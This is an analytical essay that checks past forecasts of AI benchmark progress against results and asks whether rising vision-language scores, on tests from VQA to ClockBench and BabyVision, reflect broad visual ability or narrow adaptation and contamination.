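In its 2022 tournament on global risks, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions for the same two benchmarks from AI experts and from superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on many kinds of question. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. They had not taken Minerva's result into account, and they raised their forecasts in the final round.

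The tournament covered 2024 and 2030, so in August 2023 Steinhardt had no results to grade these forecasts against and compared them with newer Metaculus forecasts instead. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would be above the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. All four figures should have been near 5% if the forecasters had judged their uncertainty correctly. This suggests that the experts did better than the superforecasters but were also too confident, though the Metaculus forecasts could themselves be wrong.

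How accurate a forecast looks also depends on which results the rules allow. The team that scored 69.6% on MATH had a method that improved accuracy by about another 10%, but it did not count because the team had trained it on data the rules excluded. Steinhardt's forecast would have looked too cautious if the rules had allowed that data.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six tasks that AI had achieved before the experts' median date and six that were late, with no consistent bias. The only outcome outside the experts' 90% intervals was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

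The experts predicted the overall amount of progress well, but they were hardly better than chance at predicting which tasks would come first. By the median dates in Alexander's table, AI should have achieved 11 of the 32 tasks by 2023, and it had achieved exactly 11. Only five of the tasks it achieved were among the 11 predicted, and picking 11 tasks at random would match about four on average.

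Forecasts for the visual tasks were also mixed. The experts expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into groups by mid-2020 and to turn a video into a new view of the same scene in 2026. Alexander dates both achievements to 2021. The experts' median date for recognising an object after seeing one labelled picture was 2024, but AI had not achieved this when he graded the survey.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and 740 experts, most of them new. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had achieved by early 2023, all of them before the new median dates. Eight were outside the experts' 90% intervals. (This list omits two tasks that he had counted as achieved when grading the first survey. Both had median dates of 2027, so including them would make it eleven early and none late.)

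Some of the experts' forecasts in the 2022 survey were for things AI could already do. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the median expert expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents might have thought this was a trick question, or assumed it meant something harder. That can't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which they expected to take between four and ten years. AI first achieved those tasks with ChatGPT, three months after the survey.

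Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. If a task is achieved in 2023, someone who always says "about six years" will be off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. The surveys partly support his suspicion. In the six years between them, the median predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if the experts had kept their original dates, and would have moved six years if they had repeated the same waiting time.

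However, the count of nine early and none late exaggerates the failure. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by 2023 a task could be early but not late, even if the experts were perfectly calibrated. But eight tasks were achieved so early that they fell outside the experts' 90% intervals. The experts had given each of these less than a 10% chance of happening so early, so if they were well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 tasks should have been achieved that early. The 2022 forecasts were therefore poor, which makes luck a more plausible explanation for the good total in 2016.

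### Five benchmarks in 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey by AI Digest about the coming year. Most had some experience in AI but not much, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year. The starting scores below include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The last column gives the error of someone who assumed that scores would not change:

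| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 too low | 47 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low | 16.7 |

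On RE-Bench, a score of 1 equals human expert performance. The forecast nearly matched the reported result, but its accuracy is less certain than that match suggests, because the result covers only five of the seven tasks and nobody had tested some of the strongest models.

The forecasters did far better than a forecast of "no change" on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast there was 88%, slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's own tests. Some forecasters had argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve and would approach a limit of about 90%. Pimpale and colleagues did no better with a statistical trend, which gave 87% for the start of 2026. Both forecasts may have overestimated the ceiling, because the benchmark's checks reject some working solutions.

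Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Some called the benchmark hard without working out what past progress implied. Many others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because this could attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do. Anyone predicting the best VQA v2 score for 2025 would likewise have had to guess that teams would stop submitting results.

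### AI 2027 and OSWorld

OSWorld is the closest of the five to a visual test, since a model has to navigate a screen. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld by about August. When the scenario was published, OpenAI's Operator scored 38%. A typical skilled person scores about 70%.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judges that this prediction came true a few weeks late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% on 29 September, and on 3 October an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% by making ten attempts and selecting one.

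However, the forecast was for the original OSWorld, while both scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version. Readers disputed whether the two versions are comparable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 28% on the original and about 36% on the corrected version, which suggests that the corrected version is easier, but Operator scored lower on it, at 31% compared with 38%.

Whether the forecast was too high or too low depends largely on which version of OSWorld is used. The forecast implied a rise of 27 points from Operator's score. On OSWorld-Verified, the rise from Operator to Sonnet 4.5 was about 30 points, slightly more than predicted. One reader estimated that the best score on the original OSWorld was only about 56% in early October, a rise of 18 points. The same problem arose when VQA v2 replaced v1. Two systems' scores moved in opposite directions between versions, so no fixed adjustment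 can make the versions comparable.

The forecasters were looking only about five months ahead, so a one-month delay means progress took roughly a fifth longer than they predicted. One of the scenario's authors noted that its overall timeline was faster than their own median expectation, so a small delay doesn't necessarily count against that author's views.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey typically made the opposite error on the same benchmark. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, which agents had already exceeded by early autumn.

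### From scores to practical effects

Respondents to the 2025 survey were less accurate about revenue and public concern than about benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

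An outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error. The survey form gave $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but a better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the better figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the result.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The company dropped one area, persuasion, and raised the other three. The median probabilities for those increases were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their average squared error is 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three ratings by one company are a tiny sample, but they provide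 no evidence that skill at forecasting benchmark scores extended to forecasting these ratings.

Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters did worse on practical effects partly because they had a smaller amount of good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores are also a weak guide to practical effects. RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas actual AI research involves huge programs and many tasks at once, so a model can match experts on the benchmark without being able to do their jobs.

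A later example is weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks a set of predictions for that year. Several AI systems earned perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, which fulfilled a prediction that AI would solve the competition's hardest problem. Another prediction, that AI would create an excellent ten-hour text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, had not come true. But the author had listed the first as a modest goal and the second as an ambitious one, which partly explains the different outcomes.

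### Which way the errors run

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the Metaculus tournament that included the COCO and image-classification questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the tournament. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance.

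Prieto cautions that some of these questions had little to do with AI. Several were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines. An earlier Metaculus tournament, with 34 resolved questions, showed no bias in either direction. The evidence that forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark scores in the early 2020s is reasonably good, but they couldn't safely correct for this by raising later forecasts. Doing so for the 2025 SWE-bench Verified forecast would have made it less accurate.

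The forecasts were also only modestly better than spreading probability evenly over all the allowed answers. Prieto used a score on which an even spread gets zero and higher is better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts for about two years ahead were no less accurate than those for under a year.

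For yes-or-no questions, Alexander cites a comparison of Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's probability only from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 0.88 on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 on all 1,373 questions, so their advantage was about 30% smaller on AI questions than overall.

These comparisons may make AI look harder to predict than it is. People write forecasting questions about things they are unsure of, not about a score that has been stuck at 99% for years. The AI questions may also have been harder than the site's other questions. The best score on a benchmark can jump but never fall, so large errors will usually be underestimates, even if forecasters are too high as often as they are too low.

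The record also contains fewer independent tests than questions. One unexpected product, ChatGPT, accounts for five of the nine early results in the 2022 survey. In December 2024, o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. A forecaster who fails to foresee such a model will be wrong on many benchmarks at once. Even if the five benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been independent, with each equally likely to be too high or too low, there would have been a 37.5% chance that at least four erred in the same direction.

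## What a rise in scores says about visual ability

The best VQA v2 score could rise because systems got better at many kinds of visual questions or because they only adapted to that dataset. Even a correct forecast of the score would not have shown which had happened. The more likely a gain is under the first explanation than under the second, the more strongly it supports broad progress in vision.

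### Weighing a gain

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a calculation:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the gain if progress is broad / probability of the gain if progress is on the dataset alone).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a gain under broad progress divided by its probability under progress on the dataset alone. In an invented example, someone starts with even odds between these two explanations and thinks a five-point gain on VQA v2 has a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The ratio is 1.5, so the gain moves the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability of broad progress.

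Suppose the same systems also gain five points on a test that other people built from other pictures. This person gives that result a probability of 0.5 if progress was broad and 0.1 if the systems had only adapted to VQA v2. The ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the systems had not gained on the second test, the ratio would have been 0.5 / 0.9 and the odds would have fallen to about 0.8 to 1.

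Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the results are independent given each explanation, and often they aren't. Two tests may both use COCO photographs or questions written by the same kind of online worker, so a shortcut learned on one works on the other. Developers may also tune a model on both tests, or report only the tests on which it improved. Suppose adaptation to VQA v2 has a 0.3 chance of raising the second score if it has already raised the first. The second ratio is then 0.5 / 0.3, and the final odds are 2.5 to 1 instead of 7.5 to 1.

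Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, but past cases of reused tests, leaked answers and transfer to new tasks help in estimating them.

### Reused tests and leaked answers

When researchers use the same test for years, they tend to keep the designs that happen to suit its questions. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known check of how much this matters in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original ImageNet procedure to collect new test photographs and ran existing systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But systems that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by slightly larger margins. Those margins should have shrunk if the gains had come from fitting the old test photographs. The researchers concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

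The result is evidence against the idea that years of reuse had produced gains only on particular test pictures. It is weaker evidence on whether the systems had adapted to ImageNet more broadly. The new photographs came from similar sources and had the same categories, so anything the systems had learned about ImageNet's style would have helped on both sets.

Another problem with general-purpose models is contamination, which means that a model has seen test material during training. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and pictures from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Stanford HAI notes that critics alleged in 2025 that Meta may have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark data, which Meta disputed. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes because the developers of the strongest models disclose little about their training.

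Pictures from a visual benchmark can leak into a model's training data without the questions, or the reverse. A model trained on captions for a COCO photograph has an advantage on VQA questions about that photograph, even if it wasn't trained on the questions. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work which found that models had memorised some benchmark answers. Partly for this reason, the researchers avoided standard eye charts in their own test of simple vision.

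If a newer model has seen more of a benchmark's questions in training than an older one, contamination inflates the gain between them as well as the newer model's score. This is common, because the questions spread on the web after the benchmark's launch. A gain between two models trained before the benchmark existed is therefore better evidence of improved visual ability than a gain of the same size two years after its release.

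### Early evidence on transfer

In the first years of VQA, gains on one kind of picture often failed to carry over to others. Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019), in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, describe two camps of researchers, one designing systems for photographs and the other for multi-step reasoning questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. Most systems that did well on one kind of picture did badly on the other. A simpler design compared well with the best systems from both camps, which suggests that researchers had fitted some of the more elaborate mechanisms to their favourite datasets.

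BEiT-3 set records on nine tasks in 2022, which is evidence of wider gains, though many teams had already worked on these benchmarks too. Tests of skills that few developers had worked on are more informative, and researchers have published several since 2024.

### Shapes that touch or overlap

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with computer-drawn shapes. The tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, identifying which letter of a word is circled in red, and counting the coloured paths that connect two stations on a simple map. Random guessing would score 24% on average. Four leading models averaged 58.07%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not measure this.

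All four models could usually count five overlapping circles, but with six or more, accuracy dropped to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, probably because its training data contained so many pictures of the Olympic logo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on circles rose from 66% to 100% when the researchers moved the circles apart. It could therefore interpret the question and count, but it made errors when the outlines crossed.

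BlindTest provides evidence both for and against the transfer of benchmark gains to new visual tasks. GPT-4o had beaten Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but scored lower on BlindTest, 50.23% against 58.48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scored 32 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 45.73%. On overlapping pentagons, the score rose from 1.87% to 77.71%. Anthropic had released both models before the paper appeared in July 2024, so training on BlindTest can't explain the gain, although the newer model may have been trained on similar drawings.

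The researchers later added Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 72.75%, and its reasoning version, which scored 71.59%. Neither beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. BlindTest scores for 2026 models are hard to find, so the remaining gap could be anywhere from a few points to about its 2024 size.

### Clocks

Alek Safar built ClockBench from scratch in 2025 to keep its pictures out of training data. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, it has 36 clock-face designs, 180 clocks and 720 questions. A model has to read the time, add or subtract some time, work out where a hand would be after a turn, and convert the time to other time zones. It must also recognise when a clock shows an impossible time. The best of 11 models scored 13.3% at launch, against 89.1% for five people.

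Stanford HAI reports that by March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% at its "High" reasoning setting, compared with about 90% for people. People's errors were also smaller, with a median of three minutes, compared with one to three hours for models.

Every score on the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* is a multiple of 1/180, so the headline figure appears to count only one answer per clock. If so, a score of 50.6% has a standard error of about 3.7 points, far too small to explain a 40-point gap.

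Clock reading did not improve along with general ability. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led a popular ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, but it scored 8.9% on ClockBench. Longer reasoning did not reliably raise scores either. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 14.4%, below the ordinary version's 39.4%.

Part of the difficulty may come from what models see in training. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock shows, probably because advertisements usually set clocks to that time. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, tested whether more varied pictures would help GPT-4.1. According to Stanford HAI's summary, training on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved results on familiar styles, but not on real photographs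 or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. IEEE Spectrum reports another drop when the researchers used a new collection of clock pictures. Someone who saw only the scores on familiar clocks could have concluded that the model had learned to tell the time.

Systems designed to read clocks can do better. *It's About Time* (2021) describes one that finds the clock in a photograph, straightens it and reads the hands. It works on many styles of clock, but it mixes up hands of similar length and once read 10:31 as 6:51. Alibaba's VQA system from the same year also had a clock module, which beat people on a handful of questions. General-purpose models still did badly on ClockBench four years later, so these gains had hardly spread beyond systems built to read clocks.

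The newest models may read clocks much better than GPT-5.4. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026), researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the 2021 clock reader to check the times on computer-generated clocks. This choice suggests that the researchers had some confidence in the two general models, but it doesn't measure the models' accuracy.

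### Children's puzzles and an "impossible" test

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests visual skills that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures or imagining a folded sheet of paper. The team took the skills from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They collected pictures from the web and wrote 388 questions of 22 types. Two experts had to agree on each answer.

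Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Results varied widely by task. Gemini scored 83.3% on one type of line-following question, while most other models scored close to zero. It scored only 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, a task on which the adults made no mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children. Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds, and most models scored below three-year-olds. This comparison is rougher than the one with adults because it used so few questions and only 20 children per age group, all from a single school population.

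The best later score is 68.5%, from Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was listed in June 2026 on LLM Stats' *BabyVision*, a leaderboard on a site that collects published results. That score would cut the gap to adults from 44 points to 26 in about five months. However, Moonshot reported the figure itself, and several of the people who built BabyVision worked there, so the company had good reason to pay attention to these skills. Developers can also let a model crop and measure a picture with code, which raises a score without improving the model's own perception.

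*ZeroBench* (Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be much harder. It has 100 questions about complicated pictures, along with 334 easier sub-questions. All 20 models tested scored zero on the main questions, partly because the researchers had dropped questions that models could answer, much as AdVQA's workers had looked for questions that fooled one system.

In April 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed a best score of 36.2% among five models on the sub-questions. In June, The Aggregate Digest reported that Seed 2.1 Turbo had scored 57.2% on the main questions, passing Muse Spark's 33.0%. Both figures are second-hand. ZeroBench has several scoring rules, including one that gives a model five attempts at each question, so the June score may not be comparable with the score of zero at launch.

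Here are the best scores found for the four tests:

| Test | Best score near launch (%) | Later best score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest | 77.8 (2024) | No higher score found | 100 (assumed) |
| ZeroBench | 0 (2025) | 57.2 (June 2026) | – |
| ClockBench | 13.3 (2025) | 50.6 (March 2026) | About 90 |
| BabyVision | 49.7 (January 2026) | 68.5 (June 2026) | 94.1 |

None of the later scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, whose results on these tests are hard to find, so some of the gaps may have closed.

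### Were the earlier gains narrow?

One argument that earlier gains were narrow is that models did much worse than people on each new test of simple vision, even after passing people on VQA v2 and coming close to experts on other benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored above 80% on MMMU, within five points of each other, but scored between 14% and 50% on BabyVision. Their difficulty with tasks such as following a line or counting blocks suggests that a high score on an exam with pictures doesn't mean a model sees well.

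Habits such as answering "5" or "10:10" also fit the narrow reading. They look like learned associations with common pictures, and they would raise scores on a benchmark built from common pictures. The training experiment with synthetic clocks is more direct evidence, because the gain shrank when the clocks looked different.

But finding simple visual tasks that models fail is weak evidence that progress has been narrow, because benchmark designers choose tasks that models still fail. Suppose there are a thousand simple visual tasks and models have gone from mastering 300 of them to mastering 900. Researchers can still build new benchmarks from the remaining 100, so they are almost as likely to find failures after broad progress as after narrow progress.

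This objection applies to some tests more than others. ZeroBench's low launch score is the least informative, because its designers chose questions that models failed. BabyVision's launch score is more informative, because Chen and colleagues based the test's categories on what children learn and included tasks on which some models did well.

### Or broad but uneven?

The other interpretation is that visual ability has grown across many tasks but at very different speeds. If so, gaps should keep closing, often without training aimed at them. About half of the initial gap on ClockBench had closed by March 2026, and about two fifths of the initial gap on BabyVision had closed by June. The gain on BlindTest from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is cleaner evidence of improvement without targeted training, because BlindTest was published after both models were released.

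Some evidence also suggests that a single improvement could help with many of these tasks. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues examined the vision encoders of two small open models, the parts that turn a picture into numbers for the language model to process. A simple classifier that used only these numbers could tell whether two circles overlapped, or how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy. The numbers therefore contained the information needed, but the language model didn't turn it into the right answer. Chen and colleagues likewise blame many errors on models having to translate shapes into words before reasoning about them. If they are right, a better connection between the encoder and the language model could improve line-following, counting and clock-reading together. However, the classifier experiment covered only two tasks, and the researchers had trained the classifier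 specifically for them.

The weak point of this reading is the phrase "without any training aimed at them". OpenAI's score on ClockBench rose from 15.0% with GPT-5.2 to 50.6% with GPT-5.4, both at the High setting. A general improvement in vision could have caused this jump, but so could adding a few million computer-drawn clocks to the training data, which would be cheap to produce. Leading developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

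Aimed training also works better on some tests than others. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 puzzles similar to BabyVision's. The model's accuracy kept improving on held-out puzzles from the same collection, but its BabyVision score rose only from 13.1% to 17.9%, and its score on line-following and similar tasks fell slightly. Such light training therefore can't easily explain a score like Kimi K2.6's. The experiment makes aimed training a somewhat less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a company could use far more data and a much larger model.

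"Broad but uneven" currently looks like the better description of progress since 2024, mainly because several quite different tests improved within a year or two. That isn't settled, though, because so many of the later scores come from the developers themselves.

### What would tell the two readings apart

Tasks that developers couldn't have aimed at would help show whether a rise in scores reflects a broad gain in visual ability or work on the tested tasks. Researchers could write 40 simple visual tasks before seeing how any model performs on them, publish a random half, keep the other half secret, and test each new generation of models on both. If scores rose by 30 points on the published tasks and 27 on the secret ones, the gains would be broad. If scores on the secret tasks rose by only 5 points, most of the improvement on the published tasks would have come from work on those tasks.

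An easier check is to test models on tasks similar to the one where scores jumped. Reading a clock takes much the same skill as reading any other dial, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* includes instruments such as ammeters, which measure electric current. If GPT-5.4 also read ammeters far better than GPT-5.2 did, training on clocks alone would be unlikely to explain the gains. This check needs many dials because models sometimes guess correctly. On one ammeter that showed 20 amperes, GPT-5 answered 26, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini's correct answer was plainly a guess.

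### Questions from blind people

Kafle and colleagues list helping people with impaired vision as one of the main uses of systems that connect pictures and language. The VizWiz dataset comes from that use. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected more than 31,000 questions from blind people who had taken a picture with a phone and asked about it aloud. Ten online workers answered each question, as with VQA.

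VQA's question writers could see the photograph and were trying to stump a robot, whereas the people who asked VizWiz's questions wanted to know something, such as what a package contained. Their pictures are often blurred or badly framed, and many don't show what the person asked about. Systems trained on VQA photographs did poorly on VizWiz at first. A gain on VizWiz is therefore closer to the independent result in the invented example than another gain on COCO photographs would be.

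VizWiz also tests whether a system can detect that a picture doesn't contain the answer, which VQA v2 hardly measures. Suppose a blind person asks 200 questions, and 50 of the pictures don't contain the answer. One system answers 90% of the other 150 questions correctly but guesses on the 50 unanswerable ones, giving 135 right answers and 65 wrong ones. A second system answers only 80% of the 150 correctly but requests a better picture for each of the 50, giving 120 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The first system would score ten points higher on a benchmark that contains only answerable questions, but it would give more than twice as many wrong answers to someone who can't easily check them.
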